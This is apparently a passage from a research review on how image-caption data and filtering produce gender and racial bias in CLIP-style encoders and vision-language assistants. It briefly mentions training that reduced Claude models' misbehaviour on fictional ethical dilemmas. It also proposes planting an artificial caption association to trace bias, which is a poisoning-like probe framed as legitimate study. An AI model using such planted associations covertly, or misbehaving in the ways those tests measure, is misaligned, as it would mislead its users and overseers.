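The same researchers also gave rare languages more weight. Seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data, and the team raised each to 1%. Image search improved greatly in those languages and got slightly worse in the others. Maori's share rose about a thousandfold from 0.001%, or about a million of the 100 billion pairs. Whoever wrote those million captions would strongly influence what the model learned from Maori, and if many came from a few government or tourism websites, the model could learn official phrases as ordinary usage.

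Some developers still put English first. Chuang and colleagues report that SigLIP 2, which was trained mostly on English data, scores 83.2% on ImageNet but 40.8% when the category names are translated into 280 languages. MetaCLIP 2 scores 81.3% and 50.2% on the same tests. The two models differ in much besides language, but someone who compared them only on ImageNet would miss SigLIP 2's weaker multilingual performance.

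Translating captions before filtering also keeps more data from around the world. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated all 128 million captions in one of DataComp's pools into English, then kept the 20% of image-caption pairs that matched best. English pairs usually dominate what a filter keeps, but after translation, most of the selected pairs came from other languages. The resulting model outperformed one trained on the same number of pairs filtered in the usual way, by 1.3 points on ImageNet (32.9% against 31.6%) and by 2.1 points on the GeoDE region where it did worst.

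Pouget and colleagues had found that translated worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy, even after a quality filter. Pool size may explain the difference. Google has billions of English pairs, so every foreign pair displaces a usable English one. In a pool of 128 million, good English pairs run out sooner, and a well-matched Turkish pair may replace a poor English one.

### Removing sexual and violent pictures

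Safety filters can change how a model shows people even when they work as intended. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes this effect in the company's image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to remove anything doubtful. The classifiers discarded about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

OpenAI checked the effect by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with and without the filter. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised pictures more often than men, that its classifiers were biased, or both. A count of caption words supported this, as the filter had made "woman" 14% less frequent but "man" only 6% less frequent.

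These numbers seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of the total. Either the filter removed far more of the pictures that taught GLIDE about women in offices, or the generator amplified a small shift. The account doesn't include counts of the men and women generated, so it's hard to judge how large the effect was.

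OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining pictures different weights in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the guess to set the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If pictures of women fell from 50% of the total to 47.8%, a classifier that used only gender would give each remaining picture of a woman a weight of about 1.05 and each picture of a man about 0.96. OpenAI used a weak classifier because a strong one might learn the filter's rule. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values, and a model fine-tuned with these weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

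The correction was meant only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, so it also restored the original surplus of male chief executives. It couldn't bring back the missing pictures. If the filter had mistakenly removed a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, that picture stayed out, and the correction gave slightly more weight to one that had passed the filter. The weighted number of women returned to its earlier level, but the data still showed them in a narrower range of ways than before filtering.

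OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company loosened its earlier broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. One stated reason was to reduce the model's bias against generating women. This looks like the better remedy because it keeps harmless pictures, while reweighting the data can only compensate for losing them.

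### Balancing women and men

OpenAI used weights to restore an existing balance, while Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to create a new one in *CLIP the Bias*, training more than 150 models to measure the effects. They distinguish representation bias, a general preference for one group, from association bias, a link between a group and something else, such as women and nursing. A model with representation bias might choose "man" over "woman" for a picture that contains neither. In the 100-billion-example study, models preferred "male" to "female" for about 85% of random ImageNet pictures, and training on ten times as much data made no difference.

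Their method gives each pair a chance *q* of staying in the dataset. For a pair that shows a person, let *s* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let *y* be 1 if the pair mentions or shows a certain occupation, and let $\pi$ be the share of women that the developer wants. The method looks for values of *q* that make two averages close to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

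The first condition sets the overall share of women, and the second sets their share within the occupation. With 25 female and 75 male mechanics and a target of one half, the method could keep all the women and 25 of the men. The second sum would then be 25 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5 = 0. In practice, the method had to remove only about 10% of the training pairs.

Someone still has to choose the target $\pi$, because caption data cannot determine which value is right. An equal split deliberately makes the data a less accurate record of who repairs cars. A developer who wanted pictures to match employment statistics would choose a different value. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open because it depends on the use.

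Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing affected them differently. Representation bias depended mainly on the last data the model processed, even if that was only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short balanced stage at the end could therefore stop a model from preferring "man" for a teapot but leave most of its link between women and nursing intact. The researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

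They also trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion well-matched pairs, one on a balanced set and the other on an unbalanced set. To measure association bias, they picked one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which person had a given occupation. The bias is the difference between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman, and the table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points.

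| Test pictures | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (FairFace) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Whole scenes (MIAP) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 means the model chose one gender 69% of the time for its most lopsided occupation, which fell to 65% after balancing. Balancing reduced the largest gap by 12% to 28%, depending on the pictures.

This result helps show how much of a model's stereotype comes from direct co-occurrence in the data, which the correlations between LAION-400M and its models couldn't show. If gender and occupation are no longer correlated in the training data and most of the gap remains, much of it probably has other causes. Some may come from errors in the automatic labels for gender and occupation. Some must come from indirect associations. For example, the researchers suggest that a model could link pilots to men because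 cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

They tried to cut such routes by also balancing related items, such as computers and briefcases. This helped with representation bias but reduced association bias less, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. The SigLIP models used this longer list, so balancing only the occupations might have worked better.

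Models trained on balanced data told men from women about as accurately as before, so balancing weakened the association without removing a distinction that models need for words like "mother" and "father". Balancing also removed pictures of people, which improved object classification but made models worse at matching captions to everyday scenes. With the better-matched SigLIP data, however, both abilities improved slightly, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

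MetaCLIP's word lists balance how often different concepts appear in the data. Thinning out the captions that mention "nurse" makes nurses rarer but doesn't change the proportion who are women, so a dataset can be balanced across concepts and still contain the stereotypes it started with.

### Rewriting the captions

Recaptioning changes the wording of captions, which filters and weights leave unchanged. Translation is the mildest form of recaptioning, and Nguyen and colleagues separated its effect from that of choosing different pictures. When they kept the pictures from the usual filter but replaced the original captions with translations, ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%, and accuracy on the worst GeoDE region fell from 68.8% to 66.8%. Translating before filtering still helped overall, because the benefit of the pictures it let through outweighed the harm from the changed wording.

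The researchers got the best results by combining the pairs selected by their original captions with those selected by their translated captions, so that many pictures appeared twice, once with each caption. This raised accuracy to 33.6% on ImageNet and 72.5% on the worst GeoDE region. Models trained on datasets of a similar size with only one kind of caption did worse, so the extra pairs alone don't explain the gain.

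A caption that a model writes from the picture departs further from the original. For the clinic's photograph, it might replace "our friendly team" with "a woman in blue scrubs standing beside a hospital bed". The new text would help a CLIP model much more in learning what scrubs look like. But the captioning model would write nearly the same sentence for the newspaper that used the photograph in a story about a strike and the shop that used it to sell uniforms. The three original texts showed that people use one picture for different purposes, and recaptioning would remove that evidence, along with any names.

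Developers can limit the loss by keeping the original text in some form. The Qwen team gave its recaptioning model the original text as input. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) describes CAPIVARA-CLIP, whose developers used the captioning model BLIP-2 to write new captions for a web dataset and translated them into other languages. They kept the original captions and added these 3.3 million to them.

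Rewritten captions also reflect what the captioning model tends to mention. This could reduce some distortions, such as the shortage of women in images captioned simply "mechanic". A captioning model that never stated gender would remove that shortage, but one that had learned from its own training captions to write "female mechanic" for women and "mechanic" for men, as people usually do, would repeat the pattern across the whole dataset in more uniform wording.

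Rewriting captions cannot remove associations that come from the choice of photographs. Some of the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words in LAION-400M remained even in Girrbach and colleagues' neutral descriptions.

Captioning models may also soften what they describe. "Guards beat a prisoner" could become "three men in a corridor", which is accurate but omits the beating. The commercial software that described moral photographs for Zhu and colleagues may have done this. If words like "victim" and "beating" helped CLIP separate cruelty from kindness, a model trained only on softened captions would have less to learn from. A company might want this in an image generator, because the generator would be worse at producing cruel scenes on request, but it would be a fault in a system meant to detect abuse.

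Translation can spread one group's habits in a similar way. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) proposes a repair for MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 that trains part of the text encoder to give translations of a caption similar embeddings. Training takes about five hours on one processor and uses no pictures, only a million English captions that a language model has translated into ten other languages. This makes search in neglected languages work better, but the translated captions keep the English writers' choices about what to mention.

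## Do these effects survive later training?

Balancing or rewriting captions changes the encoder that learns from them, but few people use an encoder by itself. Developers connect it to a language model, train the result to answer questions, and then train it again to behave well. Without retraining, an encoder's stereotypes reach its results. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced them from the embeddings into image search. It is harder to say whether they survive the later training.

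### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether more biased encoders make more biased assistants. They picked ten CLIP models, out of 29, that had similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each to the same small language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connecting network, on the same data each time.

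They measured two kinds of bias before and after this training. The first was uneven performance, such as finding the right caption more often for pictures of men than of women. The second was stereotyped association. For the encoders, they searched a set of face photographs with short descriptions of people, took the top 1,000 results for each description and computed

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_a\,\log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

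Here $f_a$ is group *a*'s share of the results and $f'_a$ is its share of all the photographs. If men are 50% of the photographs and 60% of the results, the skew is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. The test for the assistants was whether their answers and captions were more closely tied to the gender or skin tone of the person pictured than the human-written ones were.

Comparing the measures gave 28 rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most were weak. The highest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between an encoder's bias by ethnicity and an assistant's bias by skin tone. An encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably produce an assistant that did the same.

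Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the frozen language model. Each connecting network has to translate its encoder's output into the same embedding space, so the ten assistants end up alike. They conclude that an encoder's original bias becomes "largely irrelevant" to the assistant's bias.

### How far does the convergence argument reach?

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual test of significance. If the true correlation were 0.5, the measured one would fall below that threshold about seven times in ten. The starting order also changed with the test pictures, so it couldn't predict much. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

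A rank correlation has the same limit as the $R^2$ between LAION-400M and its models, and can't show how much bias carries over. If all ten encoders favoured men for "mechanic" by 20 to 22 points, and all ten assistants did too but ranked in a different order, the correlation could be zero. The encoders differed in design, dataset size and length of training, but none had learned from deliberately balanced captions. All ten assistants also learned from the same extra web captions, because their connecting networks were trained partly on 558,000 captioned pictures from LAION and two similar collections.

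The evidence for convergence also has a weakness in how similarity was measured. For each model, the researchers listed the similarity of every pair of test pictures, then took the cosine similarity between two models' lists. The average rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. But lists of positive numbers nearly always score high on this measure. If one model gives three pairs of pictures similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they rank the pairs in opposite order, yet their lists have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The connecting networks could have raised the score just by making all pairs more similar. Subtracting each list's average first would give a fairer test.

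The argument also depends on the language model staying frozen. The Qwen team, for example, later trains all the parts together, which could remove more of what the encoder learned from captions or let the language model adapt to the encoder. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models in which the original bias mattered mainly when the new training data were scarce or biased themselves. The two tasks they chose, answering questions about pictures and captioning them, often have an answer that is obvious from the picture, whereas a stereotype is more likely to show when the picture leaves the answer open.

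### Replacing the encoder in a finished assistant

A more direct test changes the encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, did this while trying to make CLIP ignore sexual, violent and hateful content. They fine-tuned a language model to turn harmless COCO captions into offensive ones, then used an image generator to illustrate the offensive captions. This produced about 165,000 sets, each pairing a safe image and caption with an unsafe image and caption.

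They then trained CLIP further to move the embedding of an unsafe picture or caption to where the original CLIP placed its safe counterpart, and to keep the embeddings of safe material where they were. Keeping the safe embeddings in place lets a developer use the new encoder in an existing system without retraining anything else.

Changing the image encoder can greatly affect what a chat assistant writes. In LLaVA, the new image encoder cut the share of descriptions judged unsafe from 62.6% to 26.7% on a set of nude and pornographic pictures. In Stable Diffusion, the new text encoder cut the share of unsafe pictures from 35.7% to 22.2% on a set of risky prompts. Listing unwanted content in a "negative prompt" cut it almost as much, to 24.4%, with no change to the encoder.

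Poppi and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp data, from which the developers had removed sexual and abusive material. When the researchers searched with sexual text, this model's top result was a nude or pornographic picture 55.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for ordinary CLIP and 8.4% for Safe-CLIP. The DataComp model's training data differed from ordinary CLIP's in other ways too, but by this measure retraining was far more effective than cleaning the data.

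The measure is flawed because it counts an accurate description of a pornographic picture as unsafe. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) shows a training example that pairs a gun on a table beside a child with a safe counterpart, a cake on a table beside fruit. An assistant that learned well from such pairs would write nothing offensive about the gun, but it also wouldn't warn anyone about it. Condez and colleagues call Safe-CLIP's approach counterproductive for moral classification for much the same reason.

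Yousaf and colleagues matched each unsafe caption with the most similar safe caption in the dataset, which for the gun was a child at a table with some food. They also trained a control model on the safe pairs alone:

| Image encoder | Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tests | LLaVA's descriptions of nude pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Trained further on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 66.8% |
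| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 31.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 25.4% |

Safe-CLIP lost 22 points of accuracy. The control lost seven points without learning to avoid anything, so about a third of Safe-CLIP's loss probably came from further training on a small dataset. SafeR-CLIP reduced the remaining loss from 15 points to seven and made the descriptions slightly safer.

### Removing gender from the encoder

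Stereotypes are harder to remove than nudity because no single picture contains them. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in an image encoder that respond almost only to women's faces or almost only to men's. They set the strongest of these features to zero, rebuilt the embedding and mixed it with the original, leaving the language model unchanged.

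| Weight on the edited embedding | CLIP's accuracy on ten easy categories | Questions that LLaVA answered differently for women and men | LLaVA's general test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 62% | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 50% | 1,454 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 41% | 1,152 |

At full strength, the intervention ruined CLIP's recognition of simple objects, and LLaVA still treated women and men differently on two in five questions. In a second assistant, InternVL2, a weight of 0.6 reduced such differences by 40% to 50%.

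So the unequal answers depend on the encoder's output, but the stereotype itself may not come from the encoder. If only the language model has learned to link women with multitasking, it still relies on the encoder for the information that a picture shows a woman. Blurring that information would make the answers more equal, even if captions had taught the encoder nothing about women except how to recognise them.

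Other attempts to separate the image side of a model from the text side have had mixed results. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) removed gender bias from one side at a time. Treating the image side helped most in CLIP, while treating the text side helped most in PaliGemma 2, which has a full language model. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) found gendered patterns in what assistants wrote about social relationships, even with a blank image or no image. Adding the real picture changed the size of the bias more than its direction.

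Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tried to measure how much the image encoder and the language layers each contribute. They asked assistants whether a picture showed, for example, a male nurse or a female nurse, and copied one layer's internal values from one run into the other. The language layers had the largest effect. Image encoder layers accounted for about a third of the total effect in one version of LLaVA and 44% in a newer one. But LLaVA's encoder processes only the picture, which was the same in both runs, so copying its values should have changed nothing. Until somebody explains those percentages, they are poor evidence of how much the encoder contributes.

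Methods that reduce bias in CLIP alone often have unwanted side effects. In results listed by An and colleagues, removing the gender direction from CLIP's text embeddings lowered the skew in image searches (multiplied by 100) from 22.9 to 15.4 for adjectives, but raised it from 33.7 to 37.4 for occupations and from 33.8 to 52.0 for stereotyped phrases. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that switching off the few components that carried most of the gender bias improved predictions for doctors but worsened them for nurses. Age bias was not concentrated in a few components.

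*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares several earlier debiasing methods on a small CLIP model. On FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled by occupation, four of these methods lowered the largest gap between women and men only slightly, from 48.9 points to between 46.6 and 47.6, and they reduced accuracy from 59.2 to about 50.

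### Racial associations without web captions

Replacing the encoder can also show whether a stereotype arises without caption training. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studied SteerViT, a model that points to the part of a picture that a phrase names. Its image encoder stays frozen while added layers learn to incorporate the text. Its developers released versions built on SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from captions, and on DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images alone.

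The researchers showed the model a grid of four people who differed only in apparent race, and gave it phrases that nothing in the pictures could match to one person over another. The first column of results shows how much more often the model pointed to the Black person when given crime words than when given occupation words. The second shows how often it pointed to the Black woman when given "the man" and a grid of four women.

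| Image encoder | Learned from captions | Extra pointing for crime words | "The man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 9.2 points | 76% |
| MAE | No | 3.0 points | 63% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 4.5 points | 55% |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 4.3 points | 47% |
| (No bias) | | 0 points | 25% |

Three other DINOv2 versions scored between 2.4 and 6.3 points for crime words, so the table doesn't establish that captions make an encoder fairer. It still shows that a model can acquire these associations when its image encoder never learned from captions. The added layers must have produced them, though "criminal" and "thief" never occur in the text those layers were trained on. A developer who cleaned up the encoder's captions, or dropped them, could still get a model that points to a Black person for "the thief".

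The chat assistant Qwen2.5-VL showed almost no such effect on the same kind of pictures (0.6 points). When asked to find the man among four women, it answered that there were no men.

### Assistants that have learned to be careful

Assistants like this one have had further training that teaches them, among other things, not to guess about people. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested what happens when a user presses such assistants to guess. The researchers generated more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, such as a faceless figure arranging flowers, and showed them to four open assistants. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost never mentioned a gender.

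When asked to guess, the assistants answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and 72% to 97% of the babysitters. More than 90% of Americans in both jobs are women. Some of the faceless figures may have had male-looking builds, since an image generator drew them and only one person checked them. But the assistants guessed "male" for 33% to 58% of the nurses, so their answers varied by occupation.

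A stereotype learned from captions would presumably have led the assistants to treat the babysitters as female. The researchers compared the assistants' internal representations of the pictures with lists of male and female words, and the representations of babysitters often leaned female. The female signal peaked in the middle layers and faded before the answer, while the male signal in other pictures kept growing. An association can thus survive inside an assistant even when a different habit determines the answer. The study can't show whether the association came from captions or from the language model's training text.

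Caution learned from text may not carry over fully to pictures. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tested assistants on questions that invite a stereotype, with and without an image. All did poorly, and most did worse with the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 29.0 points, Qwen3-VL-8B by 13.3, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B by 34.3. *CSR-Bench* suggests that the models treated irrelevant details in the picture as grounds for an answer. Some versions of InternVL3 held steady, perhaps because they treat any picture of a person as risky.

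Image generators show a similar mismatch. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compared stories written by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with pictures from the same companies' image models. The stories were biased about as often as single photographs, but the share that were neutral was closer to that of storyboards. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) tested VILA-U, which both interprets and generates pictures. Its gender bias score for generated pictures was 0.89. Fine-tuning it on image-to-text tasks lowered the score only to 0.83, while rewording the prompt lowered it to 0.56, so teaching a model to describe people differently evidently needn't change whom it draws.

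Later training and moderation can introduce differences of their own. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites audits which found that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) found that training text-only models on human preferences can amplify their existing bias against transgender and non-binary people. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that a model that learns to suppress the idea of race can become worse at noticing racial bias.

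### Training on stated reasons

Text can also teach an assistant why it should behave in a certain way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

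Captions seldom give reasons for behaviour. A model could be trained on a million captions like "nurses vote on strike action" without learning when a strike is justified. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare their texts with captions, so the size of the difference is unknown. But if reasons are what help good behaviour carry over to new situations, adding more ordinary captions is unlikely to achieve this.

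### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have changed the captions used to train encoders, built assistants on those encoders and compared how the assistants behave. Ghate and colleagues linked training data to bias in encoders but did not test assistants built on them. Poppi, An and their colleagues changed encoders that had already been trained on captions.

Researchers could train several encoders on the same pictures, some with the original captions, some with captions balanced by gender and occupation, and some with no captions. Each encoder would get the same language model and the same later training. Training several copies of each from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. They would test every assistant before and after its safety training, with open questions, forced guesses and decisions that matter, such as which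 of two job applicants to interview. They would also have to run the experiment with the language model frozen and again with it unfrozen, because the convergence argument depends on whether it is frozen.

The language model's own stereotypes would still make the comparison hard to interpret. Researchers could address this by planting a harmless association that no other text contains. For example, some of the caption sets could describe people in green scarves as "punctual" far more often than other people. If finished assistants built on those captions then preferred applicants in green scarves for a job that starts at six in the morning, and assistants built on unaltered captions didn't, the preference must have come from the captions.
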